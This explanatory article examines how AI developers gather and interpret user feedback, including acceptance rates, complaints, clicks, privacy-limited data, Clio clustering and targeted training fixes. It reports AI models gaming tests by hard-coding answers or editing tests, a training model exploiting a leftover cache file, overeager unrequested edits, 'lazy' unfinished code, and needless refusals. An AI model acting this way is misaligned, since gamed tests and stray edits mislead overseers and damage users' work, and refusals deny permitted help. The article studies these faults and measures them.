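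A developer can't tell from the logs whether a programmer who kept typing had read the suggestion. In a smaller study, 21 programmers looked back over their sessions and labeled what they had been doing at each point, such as checking the suggestion or thinking about their code. A model that predicted acceptance was right 61.9% of the time without these labels and 83.6% of the time with them. Whether someone accepts a suggestion therefore depends heavily on things the developer can't see. A rejected suggestion may also have been useful, for instance by giving the programmer an idea.

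The acceptance rate can rise even if the suggestions don't improve. Mozannar and colleagues trained a model to predict which code suggestions programmers would reject. On past data, it could have hidden 52.9% of suggestions, 91.3% of which programmers had rejected. The researchers calculated that hiding them would have raised the acceptance rate from 22.5% to 45.6%, which they expected to be an overestimate. Subtracting the hidden suggestions that programmers had accepted gives about 38%. Programmers might well welcome fewer interruptions, but the underlying model would still write the same code.

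A developer that chooses between suggestions by how often programmers accept them may also end up favouring short ones. Suppose each line of a suggestion has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others. A one-line suggestion is entirely right 90% of the time, but a seven-line suggestion only 48%. Showing one line at a time would get more acceptances, even though the programmer might have preferred the whole function.

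The researchers tested this by training a model to predict acceptance and giving it correct solutions to 164 programming problems, each cut off at every possible point. When the prompt already contained some of the solution, the version the model rated most likely to be accepted ended within the first fifth of the full solution for more than 60 problems. For at least 40, it was a single token (a word or piece of a word). Copilot's suggestions may have been short to begin with, which could explain some of this. A bias towards short suggestions is still a concern for companies such as Cursor, which uses acceptances to update a model every few hours.

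Besides acceptances, GitHub now collects data such as the changes people make to Copilot's output and how they move between files. Unlike a rejection, an edit can show what was wrong with a suggestion. GitHub began by training on this kind of data from Microsoft employees, and says acceptance rates rose in several programming languages. That is encouraging, but acceptance rates are too biased to show on their own that the code improved.

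### Feedback in ordinary replies

Users also give feedback in their replies. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, divided this feedback into five types. One of the researchers read the first 300 conversations with more than one exchange in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations from the organisation behind Chatbot Arena. Removing offensive and non-English conversations left 223. About a third of these contained feedback, with 101 cases in total.

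| Type | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating or rephrasing the request | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 |
| Asking for something missing, or for confirmation | "Are you sure?" | 24 |
| Pointing out an error and how to fix it | "No, I wanted you to..." | 18 |
| Pointing out an error only | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
| Praise | "Thank you" | 9 |

Users rarely praise a model, partly because praise has little practical benefit for them, while a correction may get them a better answer. A lack of thanks is therefore weak evidence that an answer was bad. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a language model to search the full collection for feedback, it found 173,859 examples, about 15 times as many negative as positive. Many of these were probably misidentified. In the conversations the researchers had labelled by hand, the same method found 58 of the 101 real cases and raised 76 false alarms,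 although some of those were debatable.

Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, 75 from the LMSYS collection and 34 from WildChat. WildChat's conversations come from a chatbot that was free to people who shared their logs. More than half of the labelled messages contained feedback, and very little of it was positive. In WildChat, feedback appeared in 30 of the 34 second messages and in 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onward.

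These figures don't mean that nearly every answer was a failure. All the conversations had at least two user messages, and someone who is happy with the first answer often has no reason to write again. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had also already found feedback in the LMSYS conversations. The definition of negative feedback is broad enough to include a user asking for a chart and then asking the model to label the vertical axis.

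Finding messages that contained feedback automatically was difficult. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, instructions and examples. It found 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged were correct. Its overall accuracy was 42%. About two thirds of the messages in this test contained feedback, so answering "yes" every time would have scored higher. Two of the researchers agreed with each other much better, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.70 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). A newer model would probably do better than GPT-4o-mini.

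Users' messages may not contain enough evidence for any reader to detect dissatisfaction. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) had users report their own dissatisfaction, which they did in 17.8% of cases, then tried to detect it from their messages. On the researchers' measure, random guessing scores 17.8% and perfect detection scores 100%. The best method for English conversations scored at most 15 percentage points above random guessing. Comparing a user's message with the previous one seemed to help, since a change in how someone writes can be a clue.

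### Praise for the wrong answers

Praise can mislead developers, because some users praise a model for doing things it shouldn't. Liu and colleagues used their detector to find 1,000 requests that had led to praise and 1,000 that had led to complaints in each of WildChat and LMSYS, and picked another 1,000 from each at random. The requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic, according to an automatic scoring tool. When the researchers read some of them, they found that users tended to praise a model for going along with an improper request. In LMSYS, many of these users were trying to "jailbreak" the model, or talk it out of its safety rules, and praised it to encourage it to continue.

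A developer that simply rewarded praised answers would reward some of this compliance. However, the difference in toxicity was small, and the detector was particularly poor at identifying praise. In the hand-labelled conversations, only 26% of the messages it marked as praise were praise. Refusals didn't explain the complaints, since models refused fewer than 3% of requests in every group and complaints were about as common after refusals as after other answers.

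### Whether complaints make useful training data

Liu and colleagues also tested whether complaints could improve a model. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that users had complained about. In one version they gave it only the original request, and in the other they added the first answer and the complaint. They then fine-tuned two small open models, using 20,000 of the rewritten answers in each run, and tested them on two benchmarks graded by GPT-4. MT-Bench has 80 fairly short questions, each with a follow-up. WildBench has longer and more complex requests, of which they used 500. When Vicuna-7B, one of the two models, was trained on WildChat conversations, the results were as follows.

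| Training | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Encourage praised answers and discourage criticised ones | 6.15 | 24.3 |
| Random requests, answered afresh | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| Requests that led to complaints, answered afresh | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| Requests that led to complaints, answered with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Training Vicuna on answers rewritten using the complaint gave the best result on the short questions and the worst on the long ones, where Vicuna did better with no extra training. Mistral-7B, the other model, improved on WildBench with every kind of rewritten answer, but least with those that used the complaint. One possible reason, which the researchers didn't test, is that WildBench's requests already give clear instructions, and a model that learns to guess what people left unsaid may follow them less closely.

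In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that much of the problem lies with the models that grade the answers. They planted errors in good answers, for example by changing a command that deletes inactive accounts into one that deletes every account. Then they asked a large and a small model to improve the answers, with and without feedback from a simulated user. The large model fixed 95.6% of the errors with feedback and 86.3% without it. The small model fixed 77.9% with feedback and 42.7% without it.

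The researchers next looked at cases in which only the version written with feedback had fixed the error. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a strong model, compared the two versions without access to the feedback. It chose the corrected answer 80.9% of the time for the small model, but only 54.6% of the time for the large one. With complaints from real conversations, these figures fell to 54% and 34%. A developer that relied on such a judge could conclude that feedback was useless even though it had helped the model fix what the user complained about.

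The planted errors are better evidence than the real complaints, because the automatic check of whether an answer had fixed the problem agreed poorly with a human check on the real complaints (a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors). The argument also applies more directly to comparisons of rewritten answers than to Liu and colleagues' benchmark results, because the benchmarks asked new questions and so the judge wasn't simply overlooking a fix to an earlier answer.

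Some complaints shouldn't change the model for everyone. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the first recipe wasn't wrong. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to sort real complaints, and it classified only 47.9% as ones that should affect how the assistant answers other people asking the same question. A human reviewer agreed with 86.1% of a sample of these classifications. The other complaints could still help the assistant adapt to the person who made them.

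### Leaving and coming back

Some users show dissatisfaction only by moving on. Hong and colleagues studied the messages around clicks on "dislike" and used them to write a rule for detecting answers that the user hadn't read properly. The rule counts an answer as skimmed if the next message arrives within 30 seconds and in less than 0.15 seconds per character of the answer. For a 100-character answer, the limit is 15 seconds. A fast reader, or someone who found the key fact in the first line, would meet both conditions without being dissatisfied.

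Abandonment is even harder to interpret. *TRACE* (2026) describes a system for diagnosing failures in AI agents that gives an abrupt end to a session the same weight as a thumbs-down, and gives less weight to rephrased questions and expressions of frustration. The system multiplies each signal's weight by its confidence that the signal is present, and investigates the session if the highest result is at least 0.7. Signals in its weakest category have a weight of 0.5, so no number of them can trigger an investigation without a stronger signal. This avoids false alarms, but the system could miss a user who is mildly annoyed ten times in a row.

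People often leave after a bad experience. In a sample of 2,000 complaints, Hong and colleagues found that over 83% of conversations ended immediately after the assistant responded poorly to the complaint. They don't give the figure for good responses, though, and a user whose problem has been solved may leave too.

The developer also has to decide when a session is over. Mozannar and colleagues started a new session after 30 minutes without activity. Willison habitually leaves Claude Code for an hour or a day, intending to come back, but under that rule he would appear to keep abandoning his work.

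Return visits avoid some of these problems, since people are unlikely to keep using a product they find useless. But a drop in visits takes weeks to confirm, by which time the developer may have changed the model again. It also doesn't show which answer drove someone away. And some people return because their employer pays for only one assistant.

### How clicking habits distort the approval rate

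Satisfied and dissatisfied users may click at different rates. Suppose a model gives 1,000,000 answers and 90% of them satisfy the user. If satisfied users click thumbs-up 0.2% of the time and dissatisfied users click thumbs-down 1% of the time, the developer receives 1,800 thumbs-up and 1,000 thumbs-down. Only 64% of the clicks are positive, even though 90% of the answers were satisfactory.

If s is the share of satisfactory answers, u is the rate at which satisfied users click thumbs-up, and d is the rate at which dissatisfied users click thumbs-down, then

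approval = su / (su + (1 − s)d)

The table shows what happens if people's clicking habits change but the model stays the same.

| Clicking habits | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1,800 | 1,000 | 64% |
| Satisfied users click twice as often | 3,600 | 1,000 | 78% |
| Satisfied users click half as often | 900 | 1,000 | 47% |
| Dissatisfied users click twice as often | 1,800 | 2,000 | 47% |
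| Both groups click 1% of the time | 9,000 | 1,000 | 90% |

The two clicking rates affect approval only through their ratio, so approval would stay at 64% if both doubled. A change in the ratio can also hide a real improvement. If 92% of answers were satisfactory but dissatisfied users clicked 1.5% of the time, approval would fall to 61%, and the developer might withdraw a better model.

Collecting more clicks doesn't correct this bias. With 2,800 clicks, the usual margin of error is already less than two percentage points, but it is centered on 64% when the true figure is 90%. To correct the bias, the developer needs to know how often each group clicks, for example by asking a random sample of users directly. Some of them will ignore the question, but Claude Code's session survey records dismissals, so Anthropic can at least tell how many people chose not to answer.

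### Which conversations a developer may use

Privacy settings and contracts introduce another bias, because they determine which conversations a developer can train on. OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on but disable model training?* explains that training is on by default for individuals using ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro plans, who can turn it off for new conversations. Anthropic instead asks individual users to choose. After October 8, 2025, existing users had to make a selection to continue using Claude, according to its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*.

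If a user agrees, Anthropic may keep new and resumed chats for up to five years. Otherwise it normally keeps them for 30 days. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* adds that the company doesn't train on incognito chats and won't train future models on deleted chats, though it can't remove deleted chats from models it has already trained.

On April 24, 2026, GitHub started training on data from Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ users who hadn't opted out. heise online's *Only with opt-out* notes that students and teachers who get the Pro plan for free are exempt. GitHub may train on private code that Copilot processes while an affected user is working on it, but not on private code that is only stored on its site. *The Coding Agent Data Deal* reports that Google exempts some types of account from training when people use Gemini CLI, a programming tool, but describes the terms as rather complex.

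Business customers generally have stronger protection. Anthropic's 2025 change doesn't apply to its commercial services, and GitHub leaves out Copilot Business and Enterprise. OpenAI doesn't train on data from its business, education and healthcare products, or from its service for programmers, unless the customer agrees to share it.

OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* warns that clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down may allow the company to train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. When a user gives feedback to Anthropic, the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years and removes the link to the user's ID before using it. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Data usage* said that the company would keep Claude Code feedback for only 30 days and would not train generative models on it. By May 2026, the retention period for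 transcripts was five years, and the passage on feedback no longer included the promise about training.

The resulting sample differs from ordinary use. It contains little business work, and probably less about health, money and relationships than people discuss, since users have most reason to delete those chats or keep them incognito. If someone has opted out at OpenAI, the company can train only on the conversations in which that person gave feedback, and those conversations are likely to be unusually good or bad. Copilot's exemption for students removes many beginners, who make mistakes that a developer's own engineers are unlikely to make.

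Published research has similar gaps. Hong and colleagues studied people who had joined a programme to share their conversations, and Mozannar and colleagues studied Microsoft staff who had consented. WildChat's users agreed to have their logs shared in return for free access. None of these studies includes people who would refuse such terms.

Direct talks with business customers partly make up for the missing data. Some customers also agree to share records. OpenAI, for example, lets organisations contribute their feedback, their own tests and records of how they use its models. In a meeting, a customer can explain why an error matters, which can't be learned from clicks, and early-access partners can object to a feature before its release. But the developer hears from few organisations this way, and the person at the meeting may be the manager who bought the product. That manager may care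 most about cost and security, and may not know that many of the staff have gone back to doing the work by hand.

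## From complaints to a list of fixes

In an invented example, a programmer asks a coding assistant to correct a date format in one file. The assistant does so, then tidies two other files and changes a setting that the program relied on. That week, the assistant's developer receives 40 bug reports, such as "broke my config", "rewrote half my project" and "why did it touch my tests?" Real models do have this fault. *Reward Hacking*, which summarises Anthropic's published tests of Mythos Preview, gives sweeping changes in place of a local fix as an example of "overeager" behaviour.

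The developer first has to find out whether the reports describe one fault, how common and damaging it is, and what causes it. Searching for a word like "config" would find only some of the reports, and most affected people probably haven't reported it.

### Grouping conversations by topic

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a five-step system that Anthropic built to find patterns in large numbers of conversations without having staff read them.

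1. A small model reads each conversation and answers a question about it in at most two sentences, leaving out names and other identifying details. The usual question is what the user's overall request was.
2. A second model converts each summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. Summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into clusters. It picks a number of centres, assigns each summary to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its summaries, and repeats. There can be thousands of clusters.
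4. A larger model names each cluster. It reads 50 summaries from inside the cluster and 50 from just outside, so that the name distinguishes the cluster from its neighbours.
5. The same model groups the clusters into broader categories, which analysts can browse as a map or a tree.

To protect privacy, Clio discards any cluster with too few accounts or conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such systems, gives 50 conversations as an example threshold. A model then reads the remaining cluster descriptions and removes any that contain private information. In a test on 5,000 conversations, Anthropic's automatic checker found private information in about 10% of the originals, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. When Anthropic uses Clio to investigate abuse, it turns off the size threshold and the final check, and a few authorised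 employees can trace the results to individual accounts.

Clio sorts ordinary topics well. It put 94% of 19,476 artificial conversations on known subjects into the correct category out of 20. Anthropic's reviewers judged 96% of 200 summaries of real conversations to be accurate. Most of the errors came from long conversations about several things, where the summary left some out. A complaint about a stray edit, late in a long programming session, could easily be omitted.

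The usual question sorts conversations by what the user wanted, so it would also scatter the 40 reports among clusters about dates, websites and databases. The developer would need to ask something like "What did the user object to?" instead. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that processing 100,000 conversations costs about $49, so asking a second question is affordable. Programming sessions would often cost more, because many are much longer than the 1,000 tokens assumed in that estimate.

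Rare faults are harder to find. If a fault occurs in one conversation in 10,000, a sample of 100,000 contains about ten cases, too few to meet a threshold of 50. A sample of a million would contain about 100, but the algorithm might still split them among several clusters. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't suited to finding rare problems, even very serious ones.

### Searching for failures directly

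OpenAI has since developed a method that looks for failures from the start. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how reasoning models, called AI judges, search past ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood got worse. They use only conversations that users' settings make available for improving models. For each conversation with such signs, the judges work out whether ChatGPT did something wrong that could explain the change, quote the evidence, and score the severity from 0 to 7. Models then cluster the diagnoses, which groups similar mistakes even when the topics differ.

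One of Sheahan's cases resembles the stray edits. A user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data but didn't make clear whether to delete cells or whole rows. ChatGPT assumed whole rows and provided code with no backup or confirmation. The user ran it and lost all their data. Until then, nothing in the conversation would have shown how much damage the assumption would do. In another case, ChatGPT ended eight messages in a row by asking whether to continue, which was harmless once but annoying by the eighth time.

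Models were about twice as likely to break the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for their behaviour, in conversations where the user's mood worsened as in other conversations. Sheahan doesn't give the underlying rates, but if models broke the rules in 2% of other conversations, they would break them in about 4% of these, and the judges would have to reject the other 96%. The judges also need to be capable models. In testing, GPT-5 was better than OpenAI's older o3 and o1 at finding real problems without raising false alarms, and its severity scores were closer to those of human experts. The test contained more bad behaviour than real traffic does, so in practice false alarms would make up a larger share of what the judges flag.

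*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) applies a related approach to about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, using a classifier that looks for errors, failed tests, repeated attempts and objections from the user. When sessions ran into trouble, apparent novices at the task gave up with no code written 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. A list of priorities based on written complaints would therefore tend to underrepresent novices. Anthropic published the study as economic research and doesn't say that it uses these results to choose fixes.

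### Estimating frequency and severity

Even a good detector can give a badly wrong estimate of a rare fault. Suppose that 400 of 100,000 sessions contain unrequested edits. A detector that finds 80% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other sessions will flag 1,316, of which only 320 are real. The raw count would overstate the problem more than threefold. The developer can correct it with

true rate = (f − b) / (a − b)

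where f is the share of sessions flagged, a is the share of real cases the detector finds, and b is the share of other sessions it wrongly flags. Here the formula gives the right answer, 0.4%. But if the developer believed that b was 1.2% instead of 1%, it would get 0.15%. Someone therefore has to check the detector carefully against sessions that people have read, or against a record that doesn't depend on a model's judgement. In its Claude Code study, Anthropic compared the classifier's labels with automatic records of whether code had changed, and they agreed in more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code. A coding assistant's record of which files it changed would be a useful check on reports of stray edits.

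The way a developer samples conversations also affects how common a problem seems. For some analyses, Tamkin and colleagues picked conversations at random. For others, they picked replies at random and included the conversations containing them, which makes long conversations more likely to appear. Long sessions give an assistant more chances to edit the wrong file, so sampling by reply would exaggerate the share of sessions affected.

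Severity is harder to quantify. On a scale like OpenAI's, a fault that scores 7 is worse than one that scores 1, but not necessarily seven times as bad. The invented figures below show what can happen if a developer multiplies such scores by frequency.

| Fault | Sessions per 100,000 | Severity score | Sessions × score | Minutes lost each time | Total minutes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-winded answers | 6,000 | 1 | 6,000 | 0.25 | 1,500 |
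| Unrequested edits | 400 | 4 | 1,600 | 15 | 6,000 |
| Deleted data, no backup | 10 | 7 | 70 | 480 | 4,800 |

Multiplying by the score puts long-winded answers far ahead and makes deleted data look trivial. Counting lost time puts unrequested edits first, with deleted data close behind. A developer might still start with the deletions, because a user who loses the only copy of their thesis can't get it back with an hour of extra work.

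### Finding the cause

Engineers reproduce the fault by restoring a reported project to its earlier state and making the same request many times. To compare two versions of the product, twenty runs of each would be too few. If the assistant made stray edits in 6 of 20 runs with one version and 2 of 20 with the other, a gap at least that large would arise by chance almost a quarter of the time. If the counts were 30 and 10 out of 100, the gap would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

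The engineers then change one thing at a time. In the invented example, removing the system prompt makes little difference, but when they run the previous model in the same harness, the fault appears in 8 runs out of 100 instead of 30. This suggests that the cause is in the new model's weights, so the engineers next look for what changed in its training.

OpenAI went through similar stages with ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins. In November 2025, users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began looking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the model's launch and "gremlin" by 52%. A rare word can increase that much and still be rare, and OpenAI didn't find the numbers especially alarming at the time.

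When mentions of goblins rose again with GPT-5.4, OpenAI traced most of them to the Nerdy personality. It then found the faulty reward by having Codex compare training outputs that contained the words with outputs for the same task that didn't. Users' complaints about overfamiliarity had prompted the original investigation, but the goblins were added to it at an employee's request.

### Testing the candidate fixes

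To fix the stray edits, the developer could change the system prompt, the harness or the model's training. The developer needs a test set to check whether each fix works and whether it makes the assistant avoid edits it should make. The invented test set has 100 narrow requests, taken from the reports and from sessions the detector found. It also has 100 wide requests, such as renaming a function everywhere it appears, which require editing several files. Without the wide requests, an assistant that never edited anything would get a perfect score.

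Timidity is a serious risk here because people usually leave the choice of files to the assistant. In Anthropic's study, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it, such as which files to change. An instruction to edit only files the user has named would go against how most people work.

The developer also prepares training examples in pairs. One request requires changing a single file, and the other requires changing several files in the same project. For supervised fine-tuning, each request comes with a good solution. For reinforcement learning, a program can check that the assistant left unrelated files alone and that the finished code passes its tests. The second check prevents the assistant from earning a reward by doing nothing, although the assistant could still make unnecessary changes inside the permitted file. The developer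 takes the training examples and the test set from different projects to find out whether the assistant applies what it learned to new work.

The results might look like this. The last column assumes that four sessions in 1,000 have stray edits, which lose the user 15 minutes each time, and that 100 in 1,000 involve wide requests. It also assumes that the user loses two minutes to an unfinished task and half a minute to a request for permission.

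| Candidate | Narrow requests with stray edits | Wide requests left unfinished | Minutes saved per 1,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | 30% | 5% | – |
| Prompt: edit only files the user names | 4% | 38% | −14 |
| Harness: ask before editing any other file | 3% | 5% | 9 |
| Training on the paired examples | 7% | 7% | 42 |

The prompt line looks excellent on the narrow requests, but overall it wastes more time than it saves. The narrow test cases were chosen because they cause trouble, and they are rare in real use, whereas wide requests are common. The harness change saves a little time even though it interrupts 90 of the 100 wide tasks. A developer might adopt it immediately while preparing the training, then remove it when the retrained model is ready.

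A test set this small can't show how often the fault will occur after release. To estimate such rates, OpenAI now replays past conversations with a new model, a method it calls deployment simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes the method, which uses the share of simulated conversations containing a fault to forecast how often it will occur in real use. In OpenAI's study of GPT-5.4, some kinds of bad behaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common after release. The paper reports that the simulation correctly predicted the direction of these changes 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts, which is close to chance. Coding sessions are harder to replay than chats because the assistant also needs a copy of the project as it was at the time.

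### GPT-4's "laziness"

In late 2023, users complained that GPT-4 had become lazy. It would write part of a program and leave comments where they were supposed to fill in the rest. In December, OpenAI replied through ChatGPT's account on X that it had heard the complaints and the change wasn't intentional. It said it hadn't updated the model since November 11, and that a model might do worse on only some prompts, so customers and employees could take a long time to notice.

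In January 2024, OpenAI released a new preview version of GPT-4 Turbo, which it said was meant to reduce "laziness". Users had used the same word in their complaints, which suggests that the complaints influenced the update. The announcement included no figures for how often either version left work unfinished, so it doesn't show whether the fix worked.

### Claude's shortcuts on tests

Anthropic measured a different coding fault in more detail. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, sometimes passed tests without solving the problem. If a test expected a tax calculation to return 107.50, for example, the model might write code that just returned 107.50, or change the test to match its own wrong answer. It typically did this after several attempts at a real solution had failed. The model's system card, in which Anthropic reported its tests of the model, has a chapter on this behavior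 titled "Excessive Focus on Passing Tests".

According to the card, quoted in *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking*, Anthropic noticed this fault during evaluations, and user testing missed it because it rarely occurred in normal use. Complaints after the release may have made it a higher priority, but that is an inference.

When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in May 2025, it said they were 65% less likely than Claude 3.7 Sonnet to take such shortcuts on tasks prone to them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) originally contained wrong numbers for one of its tests of this behaviour, "Claude Code Impossible Tasks". Anthropic published the right numbers in August in its *System Card Addendum* (2025) and corrected the original in September.

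Newer models still cheat when no honest solution is possible. The table shows the share of impossible coding tasks on which three models from 2026 tried to cheat. The figure for Mythos Preview comes from *Reward Hacking*, and the other two come from All Things How.

| Model | No special instructions | Told not to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% |
| Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |
| Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% |

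Opus 4.7 was no more honest than Opus 4.6 by default, but it responded much better to the instruction, an improvement that doesn't show in the first column. Small differences in the table may not mean much. Every figure is a multiple of 2.5%, as it would be if each model had made 40 attempts, and with so few attempts the gap between 45% and 37.5% could easily be chance. The tasks were also designed to provoke cheating, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary programming.

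### Needless refusals

Users have also long complained that models refuse harmless requests. The model itself can refuse, but separate safety classifiers meant to flag or block harmful conversations can also flag or block harmless ones. In November 2024, Anthropic used Clio to look for its classifiers' mistakes in a sample of 500,000 conversations. A Claude model rated how concerning each conversation was from 1 to 5, and Tamkin and colleagues looked for clusters where these ratings disagreed with the classifiers.

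The classifiers wrongly flagged people asking for help with their CVs, perhaps because a CV is full of personal details. They also wrongly flagged questions about computer security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. In other clusters they weren't strict enough, often missing translations of sexually explicit text and flagging only 31% of the conversations in a cluster of "unconstrained" role-play on sensitive themes. Making the classifiers less sensitive would reduce the wrong flags but cause them to miss even more of the role-play. The comparison relies on Claude's ratings being right, and they agreed fairly well with people's ratings of 200 conversations (a rank correlation of 0.84, where 1 is perfect).

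Anthropic also said in February 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made 45% fewer unnecessary refusals than its predecessor. *Time to Welcome Claude 3.7* mentions an outside test of 200 difficult questions about political speech, on which the model scored 198. That supports Anthropic's claim, but only for one kind of request. Anthropic's figure doesn't show how much of the improvement came from customers' complaints, since the company's own tests and staff could have found the same problem.

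### Correcting the model where it went wrong

Once a developer has identified a fault, it still has to teach the model which action to change. In ordinary reinforcement learning, one reward covers everything the model did in a session. If a coding assistant completes a task but also edits an unrelated file, it still gets a high reward, and training may reinforce the unrelated edit as well as the good work.

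Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes targeted textual feedback, a way to correct a single step in a session that may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. In one example, the model tries to use a tool that doesn't exist, gets a "Tool not found" error, and carries on successfully. One error among hundreds of tool calls barely affects the final reward, so Cursor inserts a hint, such as a list of the available tools, just before the message containing the error.

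With the hint in its context, the same model is less likely to choose the missing tool and more likely to choose a valid one. Cursor treats the model with the hint as the "teacher" and the model without it as the "student". It then adjusts the weights to move the student's probabilities towards the teacher's for that message only. Training also continues to use the ordinary reward for the whole session.

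Training measures the gap between student and teacher with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In one common form, this is

D = Σ p ln(p/q)

where p is the student's probability for each option, q is the teacher's, and Σ means adding up over all the options. Suppose the student gives the missing tool a probability of 60%, a valid tool 30% and everything else 10%, while the teacher gives them 5%, 85% and 10%. The divergence is about 1.18. If training moves the student to 20%, 70% and 10%, it falls to 0.14, and it would reach zero if the two matched. The finished model then behaves more as if it had seen the hint, without needing it.

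For the stray edits, the developer might insert the hint "The user asked for a change to this file only" just before the assistant opened another file. The method would work only if the hint improved the assistant's behaviour. If it made the assistant reluctant to edit anything, the training would teach that reluctance too, so the developer would still need the wide requests in its test set.

Cursor used the method to correct coding style and how the model communicates, but doesn't say which of these corrections began as customers' complaints. It also doesn't report the method's results separately. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 scored 63 on an independent index of coding ability, behind Claude Opus 4.7 at 67 and GPT-5.5 at 65. But Cursor had also trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many artificial tasks as Composer 2, so we can't tell from the score how much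 the hints contributed.

Those extra tasks created new faults. In some, the model had to rebuild a feature that had been deleted from a program, and the program's tests provided the reward. In one case, the model found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover part of the deleted code. Cursor found such tricks through automated monitoring.

### Changing the reward and the tools

Cognition, which makes the Windsurf code editor, used staff feedback to change the reward itself. *Introducing SWE-Check* (Feng, Ling and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that Cognition developed with the company Applied Compute to look for bugs in a programmer's latest changes. Staff first tried existing models for this job and found that the ones good enough were too slow and expensive. The two companies then trained an open-source model for it, and staff tried each version.

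Early versions flagged many harmless changes as bugs. The reward came from a measure that combines precision, P, the share of reported bugs that are real, with recall, R, the share of real bugs that the model reports:

f = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

β sets the balance between precision and recall. With β = 1, a model with 80% precision and 40% recall scores 0.53, and so does a model with 40% precision and 80% recall. With β = 0.5, the first model scores 0.67 and the second 0.44. After the complaints about false alarms, Feng and colleagues changed β from 1 to 0.5.

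They couldn't use this formula directly as the reward for each attempt, because the average of the individual scores differs from the score calculated from average precision and recall. If one attempt has P = 1 and R = 0.2, and another has P = 0.2 and R = 1, their scores with β = 0.5 average about 0.40. But average precision and recall are both 0.6, which gives a score of 0.6. Feng and colleagues therefore replaced the formula with a straight-line approximation around the model's starting performance:

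reward = ½P + R

This seems to favour recall, the opposite of what staff had asked for. The weight on precision, relative to recall, is R²/(β²P²), so a weight of ½ implies that the model started with recall at only about 35% of its precision. There was therefore much more to gain from finding additional bugs. With β = 1, the weight would have been just ⅛, so changing β made false alarms count four times as much relative to missed bugs.

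Staff noticed that the model kept reporting false bugs that it could have ruled out by looking up a variable's definition. It had no efficient way to do that, so Feng and colleagues gave both Windsurf and the training environment tools for finding definitions and references, then retrained the model. Changing the reward alone might have taught the model to stop reporting such cases without helping it understand them.

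Feng and colleagues also used staff behaviour to set the penalty for slowness. They measured how long people waited before switching away from an early version, and based the penalty on the share who would have left by the time an answer arrived. They added the penalty only in a short second phase of training. When they included it from the start, the model tended to become very fast but missed real bugs.

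On test cases similar to its training data, the model began 0.09 behind Claude Opus 4.6 on F1 (the measure with β = 1), and training closed the gap. Feng and colleagues also tested it on bugs from Cognition's own code, which they had kept out of training. There the gap narrowed from 0.49 to 0.29, so the model was still well behind on the kind of work its testers did every day.

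## Training on recorded user feedback

Cursor and Cognition identified specific faults and designed training to correct them. A developer can also train a model to give responses users tend to like, without first identifying faults. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta tried this with its Meta AI chatbot by rewarding responses that seemed likely to get a heart emoji.

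Others had already trained chatbots on user feedback. BlenderBot 3x, a Meta research project from 2023, learned from people's reactions and written criticism. That year Chai, an app for chatting with AI characters, used signs of engagement to choose between possible replies.

### Why Meta chose hearts

A user gives a "Love" reaction by holding a finger on a response and choosing the heart. Han and colleagues call this implicit feedback, although the user gives it on purpose. Only about 0.1% of messages get a "Love" reaction, but Meta AI has enough users for this to be sufficient for training. The heart is clearly positive, and people who used it were more likely to keep using the chatbot.

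Han and colleagues compared users' reactions on their first day with whether they were still active 8 to 14 days later, adjusting for factors such as how many messages they had sent. An increase of 10 percentage points in the share of responses that got a heart was associated with an 8% increase in the odds of staying. The odds are the number of people who stay divided by the number who leave, so if half of users normally stay, an 8% increase raises that share to about 52%. Thumbs-up was associated with a 5% increase in the odds, and thumbs-down with a 7% decrease.

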